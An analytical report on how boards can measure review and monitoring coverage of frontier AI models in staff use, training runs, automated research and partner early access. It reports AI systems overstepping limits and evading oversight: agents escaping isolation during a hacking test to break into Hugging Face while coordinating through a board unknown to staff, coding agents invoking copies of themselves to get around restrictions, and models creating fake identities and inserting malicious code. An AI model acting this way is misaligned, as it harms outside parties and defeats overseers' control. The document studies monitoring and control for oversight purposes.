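If OpenAI's board had been tracking review completion, and staff had run all the evaluations then required, the figure would have been 100% on the first day of use. It would have stayed at 100% as the failures came in and during the pause, because the definition never makes a completed review incomplete again. A more useful indicator would count the approval as withdrawn once staff found a serious failure that the tests should have caught. The board would then have seen a valid review, a period without one, and a second review of a different configuration with new training and a new monitor.

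The board would also have needed dates and names. OpenAI does not say who decided to start, pause and restore staff access to the model. It also does not give the dates of those decisions, so outsiders cannot calculate how long employees used the model before the company recognised the problem.

### Entry conditions for staff use

The two developers have since described, in varying detail, what a new model must go through before staff use it. Google DeepMind's known commitment applies to a later step.

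| | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that calls for a review | First deployable version of a model, before agentic staff tools | Move from isolated research use to ordinary staff use | First external deployment |
| Tests before staff use | Quick alignment and security checks; rehearsals and more realistic agentic tests planned | Alignment and ease of monitoring, including replays of staff coding sessions | No answer published |
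| Safeguards during staff use | Vary with product, type of harm and use | Same misuse filters as the public version; monitoring of all frontier-model use | No answer published |
| Who decides | Research leaders, in the Mythos Preview case | A safety review, with possible checks by an advisory group and oversight by a board committee | No answer published |

OpenAI set out its conditions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had tightened them after an incident in July, when a research model escaped isolation during an internal hacking evaluation and broke into another company's systems. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before moving to the next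 stage.

When a model moves to internal deployment, staff stop using it inside an isolated research environment and start using it for ordinary work, for example in an employee version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞, because the model's actions can now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

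Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Monitoring is easier, for instance, if a model's written reasoning shows when it is about to cheat. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security limits, and others replay records from the company's coding tool to see how the new model tends to behave. The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons must be in place as for the public. By default, employees must run the coding tool with a system that assesses risky actions and sends them back to the user.

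These conditions address some of the earlier criticism. Stix and colleagues had worried that developers would run weaker safeguards on staff versions than on public ones, and OpenAI now says that the main misuse filters are the same. The company also monitors all internal use of frontier models, especially for confidential data leaving its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) notes that the company was already monitoring staff use before the summer. The company has since extended this monitoring to more of its research work.

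Third parties test OpenAI's most capable models before public release but not before staff use, according to 日本時事新聞. That fits OpenAI's answer of "after" in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The account also mentions no minimum testing time before internal deployment, so a completed review could have taken a month or an afternoon.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to examine models during training and internal use. One claim that Apollo will assess, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely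 read newsletter on AI, welcomes the arrangement but says that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. The assessors may catch problems that an internal review missed, but the arrangement as described does not hold a model back until they have finished.

The meaning of a completed review also depends on OpenAI's rules about who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. The group's options include approving deployment and asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the November arrangements, the group may check decisions at each stage but is not required to, so it might never see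 some of them. Leaders could also overrule the group and the review would still count as complete. The board committee should therefore receive the recommendation and the decision as separate entries.

Anthropic's stated condition is narrower. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would repeat the testing before internal deployment of future models, rehearse it beforehand, and run more evaluations inside the agentic tools that staff use. These changes address the faults it had found. Anthropic did not say which results would keep a model from staff. Unless a board settled that in advance, the review would be only a judgement made under time pressure by people waiting to use the model. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, but its public account does not give the standard as a number or a list of required results.

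Google DeepMind's known commitment covers only external deployment, and the company published no answer to the Future of Life Institute's question about the testing it requires for broad internal use. It may well test models thoroughly before employees get them. METR lists the timing of evaluations as a common element of developers' safety policies, but "before deployment" can mean before launch, before staff use, or both. A Google DeepMind director who saw that 100% of required reviews were complete would still have to ask whether the company requires one before staff use. If it does not, the figure would be the same however long employees had been using the model.

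## Review of training runs and automated research

A model can be reviewed before staff use it because there is an identifiable version to review and a known day when employees receive it. During training, the model changes constantly and may act with tools weeks before any employee gets it. In automated research, agents can start further agents without anyone's approval. A board that wants to know how much of this use has been reviewed has to decide what to count.

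### Why this use is hard to count

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run became unstable. The agent starts ten others, and each of the ten launches five experiments. The company could record this as one request, 11 agents or 50 experiments. If reviewers had approved only the first agent, review would have covered 100% of requests, 9% of agents and none of the experiments.

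Some of these extra agents are unwanted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents had found some that called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. Employees can't declare agents they don't know about, so a deployment register (a list of every configuration in use) should draw on the system that allocates computing power.

Reviewing every snapshot from a training run is also difficult. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. At that pace, a run that saves a snapshot every day for 40 days would need 40 reviews, each ending as the next snapshot arrived. It is more practical to review the run as a whole, covering its tasks, tools, isolation and monitoring, and the level of ability at which reviewers must look again.

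One session can also be training, testing and productive work at once. An agent in training might fix a real fault in the company's code, receive a score for the fix and then learn from that score. How the company labels the session matters because companies' rules depend on the label. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. A session labelled as training might therefore not get a review that it would need if it were labelled as internal deployment. A company could avoid this by applying the strictest rule that fits any of the session's purposes.

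### What OpenAI's 99.9% referred to

In March, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. The AI monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

The figure covered coding agents only. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. The monitoring had not applied to "all inference and training runs using tools". (Inference means running a model to produce output.)

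Both statements can be true, because a company can monitor nearly all of its staff's coding sessions and still miss much of its research. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to work out its overall coverage in March. The table uses invented numbers for one week at an imaginary developer to show how large the difference could be.

| Type of use | Agent-hours | Monitored agent-hours | Coverage |
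|---|---|---|---|
| Staff coding | 2,000 | 1,998 | 99.9% |
| Reinforcement learning runs | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Evaluations | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Other research with tools | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All use | 10,000 | 5,498 | 55% |

This developer could truthfully report coverage of either 99.9% for coding or 55% overall. If it doubled its reinforcement learning the following week without monitoring any of the extra hours, overall coverage would fall to 37%, while coding coverage would stay at 99.9%.

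All these percentages measure only monitoring. Staff could monitor an entire run that nobody had approved, so a board needs separate figures for monitoring and review.

Monitoring can also fail even where it applies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

### The Hugging Face incident

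In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led OpenAI to tighten its conditions for staff use. METR and the research group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for about 95% of that activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part.

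The agents had coordinated through a message board they had built. OpenAI did not appear to know about the board, and its staff later said the agents had worked together for months before the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). No one could have learned of this coordination from the 99.9% figure, whether the monitors did not cover those sessions or missed the warning signs in them.

The agents' tasks came from a hacking benchmark. METR estimated that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be broken into by the intended route. An agent given an impossible task and scored on success has a strong incentive to find another route. Reviewers who examined the evaluation beforehand could have asked how many tasks were solvable and what the agents might do when they got stuck. OpenAI's long-running model had already shown this kind of persistence when staff used it.

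No published OpenAI rule clearly required such a review. The Preparedness Framework covers some internal-only agents, and the unreleased model may have been one of them, but OpenAI has not said whether it treated the model as one. The governance framework from May addresses models that get around oversight, but only those OpenAI has deployed, and a model under evaluation is arguably not deployed.

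OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability High, one level below the top. That rating doesn't establish that a particular test environment could contain the model, let alone several models working together.

The break-in happened during testing, and testing counts in a developer's favour on launch-based indicators. If OpenAI had later launched the unreleased model from the same snapshot, the days its testers spent on this evaluation would have counted towards testing time. The indicator would have improved even though the model was harming another company that week.

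The incident also raised the question of whether the models had already reached Critical, the top level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading they had. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Johnson's reading is plausible, but it depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and how general the agents' instructions were. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

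Developers normally evaluate a model to find out which level it has reached, and then choose the safeguards. In this case the evaluation itself caused the damage, so the isolation around a hacking test has to match the ability the model might have, which may be well above the level in its last assessment.

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research was limited to seven questions about one week, although the activity had begun earlier and continued later. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to researchers. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the records, even though one of those models had taken part in the activity. In one case, an analysis agent described an action without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents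 did that week, but weak evidence of how long or how widely OpenAI's models had been behaving this way.

Anthropic and Meta have also separately reported models escaping isolation during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A developer that registers only its own runs would miss tests like the institute's, where someone else runs the model.

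### The pause in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

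OpenAI acknowledged that these steps substantially delayed its research. But it defined which models the two-week pause covered by their intended use, as a launch-based indicator would. The company may have paused training on research-only models too, but its description doesn't include them, even though an unreleased model had done most of the damage.

OpenAI also now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and it has designed its network controls so that one compromised job cannot reach the internet on its own. The strictest rules apply to hacking-related work and to Astra, a forthcoming model at the time. Astra had not been involved in the incident, but OpenAI thought it might have Critical hacking ability. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard, starting with safety and alignment work.

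By late October OpenAI had built offline environments for training and evaluation and had used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking agents found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. An approval based on isolation should therefore expire when the attackers become more capable, even if the environment has not changed.

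### How OpenAI widened its monitoring

Between August and November, OpenAI extended its monitoring several times, and each announcement defined the covered work differently.

| Date in 2026 | Work that OpenAI said it monitored | Work outside that description |
|---|---|---|
| March | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Training, evaluations and other research |
| 7 August | All use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation | Other models |
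| 18 August | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; all Astra inference with tools | Weaker models; Sol's use of tools in other research |
| 29 October | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Models below that level |
| 18 November | All internal use of frontier models | Models that OpenAI does not class as frontier |

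In August, the cut-off for training and evaluation was Sol. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives Astra, a stronger model, as the cut-off but no longer includes the condition about tools. The list therefore does not show steady growth. OpenAI probably did not stop monitoring Sol-level training, and nothing it has published suggests otherwise, but an outsider cannot tell whether total coverage rose between the two dates because the company gave no total for either.

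Sessions described as "monitored" can also receive different amounts of scrutiny. The system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. Anything worrying goes to an AI reviewer and then, if necessary, to automated investigators that use more computing power and can examine the whole sequence of actions. A session can therefore count as monitored when only the initial detectors have checked it. This staged approach is a sensible use of computing power, but a board should know what share of sessions reached each level.

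OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing of the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If that rate applied to every hour in the invented example above, monitoring would add 11% to the agents' total inference computing at 55% coverage and 20% at full coverage. To reach full coverage, safety staff would have to take the extra computing from research or buy it. When computing power is scarce, a company may be tempted to narrow its definition of the work that needs monitoring.

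OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing the activity. This target excludes any time before detection. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in those 60 minutes.

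OpenAI can now stop an agent much faster than it can decide to do so. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the November measures, OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is the larger improvement because it removes the wait for a human decision, but it works only for breaches that software can reliably detect. To measure the whole delay, OpenAI would have to record when the harmful action began as well as when the alert went out.

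On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. If the tool lists every workload, including those the monitors do not reach, it could provide the total missing from OpenAI's coverage claims. OpenAI would still have to publish separate figures for each kind of work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already treats monitoring during training and during internal deployment as different methods, so reporting their coverage separately would be natural.

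### Safety documentation for training runs

Monitoring begins once a run is under way, but on 28 September OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar view of the timing. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, though the institute does not seek to impose requirements.

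Safety cases usually concern finished systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, because training changes the model. Test results from the current snapshot can support only part of the argument, and the rest of the support has to come from the run's environment, monitors and stopping rules.

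*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines, which call for evidence on all of these. Under the guidelines, staff should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model notices tests and changes its behaviour. They should isolate the run in several layers and keep attacking those layers to find faults. Monitors should catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company should also keep unalterable records of every agent's actions in training, evaluation and internal deployment.

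An employee who did not write the safety case then looks for flaws in its argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Research leaders' performance reviews also hold them accountable for the case and for the response to any incident.

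This procedure is stronger than the one Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, in which research leaders considered a single recommendation. The head of safety can stop a run alone, and the dissent report gives the others a reason to hesitate. But everyone with a veto works for the company and may be under pressure to keep the run going. OpenAI would let internal overseers, such as the Safety and Security Committee, see the safety case and would give auditors enough access to check it. The proposal as described gives neither group a veto.

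The guidelines also say when an approval should end. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately. Staff can use this rule to measure the share of a run's active days that had a valid safety case. For example, suppose the safety case for a 30-day run is signed at the start of day 4, staff find a flaw at the start of day 15, and they sign a revised case at the start of day 18. If the run never stopped, it had a valid case on 24 of 30 days, or 80%. If the company paused the run during the revision, it had a valid case on 24 of 27 active days, or 89%. The share of documents completed would be 100% in both situations.

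*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports the principle that developers should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects of its output if necessary. This may be the most useful principle for automated research, because a model that writes code, grades other models or produces training data can affect its successors long after staff have switched it off. To trace these effects, a deployment register would have to link each model to the models that helped to build it.

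The strongest criticism of safety cases, made by Westover (2026) in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover adds that reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to continue, and companies could end up taking the same risks with the reviewers' approval. OpenAI concedes some of this, calling safety cases an aspiration and doubting that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

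Westover also objects, much as METR did about testing before launch, that a safety case before deployment comes too late to prevent the theft of a model or the methods for building it. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by moving the decision into training. It doesn't address the objection about evidence. That objection seems right to me for any claim that a whole run is safe. Staff can still use the documentation to answer smaller questions, such as whether anyone has attacked the isolation, who receives an alert at night and which tasks are impossible to solve. Those questions mattered in July, and answering them doesn't require a mature science of risk.

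Westover warns that safety cases might also discourage companies from running tests in which a model could behave badly. This would distort coverage figures. For example, a developer with ten reviewed evaluations and five unreviewed ones could raise its coverage from 67% to 100% by cancelling the five, but it would then know less about its model. The board should see the number and kind of evaluations as well as the percentage.

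OpenAI said in September that it was putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. It has not published a completed safety case for a run or said whether anyone has used the veto. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, sets out how the company will investigate and publish cases of misalignment, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The September guidelines add that affected third parties should be told about such cases as soon as possible.

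### Measuring how far research is automated

A company can know which training runs it has reviewed without knowing how much of its research is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes several ways to track this, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them.

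The capital share of spending is fairly easy to calculate from accounts. A company that spends $80 million on computing and $20 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. But the share also rises when a company buys more processors for an ordinary training run that people designed and supervise. The share is better evidence of automation if the company can separate the computing power that agents use for research from the power it uses to train models, which is difficult when one run serves both purposes.

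How researchers spend their time is closer to what a board needs to know. If they stop writing code and direct agents instead, automation has clearly advanced. The hours they spend checking agents' work matter even more for safety. A team that checks for 100 hours a week while its agents work for 1,000 has one hour of checking for every ten agent-hours. If the agents' work grows to 10,000 hours and the checking stays at 100, the ratio falls to one in 100. Automated monitors can make up some of the difference, but the board should at least know that it is relying on them.

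Incident counts are the hardest to interpret because they depend on how much the company monitors. Suppose a developer finds six incidents in 3,000 monitored agent-hours, then extends its monitoring to 10,000 hours and finds ten. The count has risen by two-thirds, but the rate has halved, from two incidents per 1,000 hours to one. Even the rate could be misleading if the newly monitored work was already safer. OpenAI's six reports from September are examples it chose to publish, so they don't show the total number of incidents or the rate.

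These measures are becoming more useful as automation speeds up development, which METR has estimated is already happening at Anthropic. If a new model arrives in half the time, twice as large a share of each model's time in use passes before a three-week review is finished. A board that sets fixed review deadlines would have to shorten them as research speeds up, or hold back new models until their reviews are finished.

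Among other stopgap rules, Westover proposes a law barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule would be far easier to check than a safety case, because an inspector would need only the model's date and a record of where it ran. It would also give reviewers time to find problems before a model helped to build its successor. But it would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents broke out during a test, and developers have to test models while they are new.

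## Review of early access for partners

Developers usually give a new model to outside testers and early-access partners before launch. Testers examine the model and report what they find, while partners use it for their own work. A bank that uses an unreleased model to search its software for security flaws is relying on the model rather than assessing whether anyone should rely on it. If a developer counts this use as outside testing, it overstates how much scrutiny the model received.

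### Testers and partners

The two groups are easy to count together because they get access at about the same time, often through the same software interface, and both send comments back. Developers' wording adds to the confusion. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the model had carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day for the payments company Stripe "during early testing". The work would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe may well have been judging the model, but this was also ordinary engineering work. In the same post, Anthropic used the phrase "external partners" when describing an outside test of how Fable 5 handles hacking requests.

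An outside tester investigates an agreed question and reports to someone who can delay the release, while a partner works to its own deadlines and mentions a fault if it happens to notice one. For example, if a developer gives a model to 60 organisations and only six have a testing brief, it has six outside testers, however much feedback the other 54 send. An organisation that does both jobs counts as both a tester and a partner.

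Anthropic distinguished outside testers from early-access partners in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had a 24-hour internal review in February. Outside testers, including government bodies, examined hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The partners' terms of access limited them to cybersecurity. Their work could reveal a lot about the model's hacking ability, but it would not have produced evidence about biological weapons, however many partners took part.

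### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix that software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic expanded access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who received access | System card |
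|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff | None yet |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Many of the partners | None yet |
| 7 April | Project announced, with 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Published that day |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, each after meeting security requirements | The April card |
| 9 June | Existing users could move to the next model, Mythos 5 | New card published that day |

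Mythos Preview had no general launch, so a launch-based indicator would have missed all of this, including the June expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the original group at roughly 50 organisations, so the new members would bring the total to about four times that number, in more than 15 countries.

Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview, which it had never done before for a model it was withholding from general release. But many partners were using the model before the card came out. Anthropic does not say when they started. By its account, it decided to involve partners after staff began using the model on 24 February, so partners had access for at most 42 days before the card was published.

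During those weeks, Anthropic's staff were finding that early versions sometimes got around restrictions. The announcement does not identify which version the partners had. If it was an early one, the partners faced the same risks on their own systems before any public account of the problems, though Anthropic may have warned them privately.

Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partner organisations it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to give partners the model quickly, but also a reason to check beforehand what the model does when it has access to such code.

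Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, test compiled programs, and simulate attacks on their systems. It promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities had been fixed. Partners would share information with one another where they could. These plans all concern faults in software, and neither announcement mentions a duty for partners to tell Anthropic when the model itself misbehaves, although the contracts may contain one.

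The number of partners also understates how many people could reach the model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

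A list of partner organisations would not have included this group. A list of accounts would have been more useful, but only if someone had regularly checked that every active account belonged to a named person with a reason to have it.

Google's terms for a similar scheme come closer to that. Its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced early access to advanced Gemini models for a group of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' backgrounds, and partners may admit only their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Partners must authenticate each user, track employees' access and use, and not share access with others. A partner that follows these terms therefore knows how many people use the model. Google's board would know too if partners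 had to report the number to Google, but the published terms do not mention such a requirement.

### One model in several configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, also has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners.

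| Users | Hacking safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | On | On | Fable 5 |
| Project Glasswing partners | Lifted | Apparently on | Mythos 5 |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | On | Lifted | Both names used |

The launch post uses two names for three configurations, and the biology version is Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. A board that required one review per model name would see two completed reviews but could not tell which, if either, covered the version given to biology researchers.

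Anthropic reports in the joint system card for the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 configurations that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tests such as developing exploits. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus takes over the work. A finding that Fable 5 poses an acceptable hacking risk is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5 does. For Mythos 5, the reviewers have to rely on who the partners are, what they are allowed to do and how well they protect their accounts.

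The difference may matter even more for biology. Anthropic judged that the model falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a benign exercise on protecting rice from disease, biologists paired with AI specialists took 16 hours to produce plans that graders thought would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. The classifiers keep most of this ability from the public, but the version for biology researchers lacks them, so its safety depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses and monitors the researchers.

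The tests behind the system card covered several versions of the model. For each test, Anthropic chose either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 and noted which. Much of the biology work with human experts used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic expected to have broadly similar abilities to the final Mythos 5, though it did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators different versions, some of which had not been trained to refuse requests.

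When reviewing each configuration separately, reviewers can reuse results that depend on the weights and concentrate on what differs, mainly the safeguards, the users and their permissions. For example, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour such as deception in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable, since classifiers block requests without changing the weights.

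A change of users can affect the misalignment analysis too. For the June release, Anthropic considered whether the model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers or decisions in major governments. It had left both risks out of scope for Mythos Preview, and added them because Fable 5 was open to everyone. Yet Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, had been Glasswing partners since April. Limiting them to security work reduces the risk, but security work can give a model access to important code. A review of the April partner group could have recorded why Anthropic thought the risk did not apply.

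A configuration can also change while its name stays the same. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had changed how Fable 5 responds to requests about building frontier AI models. Later, a US export control directive suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Reviewers who had approved the original partners would need to check whether the organisations and safeguards were still the same.

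On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, each including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. If each level has its own safeguards, the programme has nine combinations of model and safeguards. Opus 5.5 is also available outside the programme, so a review of "Opus 5.5" might cover the ordinary version or one with fewer restrictions.

### Gemini models and their missing cards

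Google publishes model cards, which describe its models and the tests run on them. People outside the company used at least one Gemini model, and possibly a second, before Google published its card.

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google rolled out in late 2026, is the uncertain case. By early December, Carbon was open to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to one of Google's paid plans, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements.

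Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card dated 13 October for a related model, Gemini 4 Argon, but none for Carbon. The newest entry is from 5 November, so Google may have published Carbon's card after that, and outsiders cannot tell from the list whether the first users had a card. A late card would not be evidence that testing was late, because a company can finish its tests and publish the results afterwards.

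Google gave that explanation in the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released as "experimental". On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the card. Fortune called this an apparent violation of Google's safety promises, including its promise at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments.

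The claim of a delay is well supported because Google did not dispute that the card was missing. The charge of a broken promise is weaker because Fortune's description of the Seoul commitment includes no deadline. Even so, people were using the model without the information Google had promised to publish, and outsiders could not check Google's statement about testing. Google eventually published the card. Its list dates the card's latest update to 27 June 2025, which does not establish when the card first appeared.

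A company can also keep the "experimental" label on a model that is no longer new. According to a footnote to the list, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and the list has no card for it. If experimental models do not need cards, a company can avoid publishing one by never removing the label. The count of days without documentation should therefore start when the first outsider gets access, whatever the company calls the release.

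### Partnership on AI's release types

Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, made an earlier attempt to match review to access. Under *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023, a developer selects one of three capability levels and one of four release types, then gets a list of practices for that combination. Under open access, anyone can obtain the weights. Under restricted access, people use the model through a service that the developer controls. Closed development keeps the model inside the organisation apart from limited outside testing, and a research release demonstrates an idea with a model that is not ready for commercial use. A developer that releases a model in phases should select the current stage and return to the guidance as its plans progress.

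For a frontier model in closed development, the list includes internal evaluation, attempts by insiders and outsiders to provoke failures, and protection against leaks, but not public reporting, monitoring after release or incident reporting. A later checklist for restricted access, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, includes all three. It also includes outside evaluation before deployment, checks on users' eligibility, and use in limited, experimental settings before full deployment.

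Project Glasswing belongs under restricted access because the partners were using the model for their own work. But the guidance leaves the choice of category to the developer, so a developer that loosely described such partners as testers could choose closed development, which has a shorter list and no duty to report incidents.

Restricted access is also a very broad category. As long as the developer keeps the weights, it includes both a model that 50 vetted organisations can use and one that anyone can buy through an online service. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would both fall into it, although Anthropic lifted safeguards for only one of them. The guidance was right to tie review to access, but developers need to describe that access in more detail than four categories allow.

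### What to record for each partner release

The deployment register should have a separate entry for each configuration given to each group of partners. Anthropic's announcements and system card provide only part of the information needed for the original Mythos Preview partners' entry.

| What to record | Public information on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model named; version used before 7 April not identified |
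| Organisations and accounts | Roughly 50 organisations; no number of accounts |
| Permitted uses | Defensive cybersecurity |
| Review date | System card dated 7 April; no separate date for approving partner access |
| Incident reporting duty | None mentioned in the announcements |
| Days from first access to published documentation | Several weeks, at most 42 days |

Anthropic presumably has most of the missing details in its own records, and a board could ask for them. The board should look first at the review date, which must come before the first partner gets access. If the safeguards or permitted uses change later, the entry needs a new review and date. The start of partner access may also matter legally, since some laws define deployment as access by third parties.

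Staff calculate the documentation gap by subtracting the date when the first partner got access from the date when the company published its account of the model. They should do this separately for each group, because an average would hide the fact that the earliest partners got access before the account was published. The gap for those partners is positive. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on or after 2 June could read a system card that had been public for at least 56 days, so their gap is −56 days or lower.

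A developer may have a good reason to delay publication. Announcing that a model can break into widely used software might alert attackers before partners have repaired anything. The developer can then give partners a private account of the model's known faults on the first day and publish a fuller one later. If partners got the model and the private account on 3 March, and the public account followed on 7 April, the gap would be zero days for partners and 35 for everyone else. The register should include both figures.

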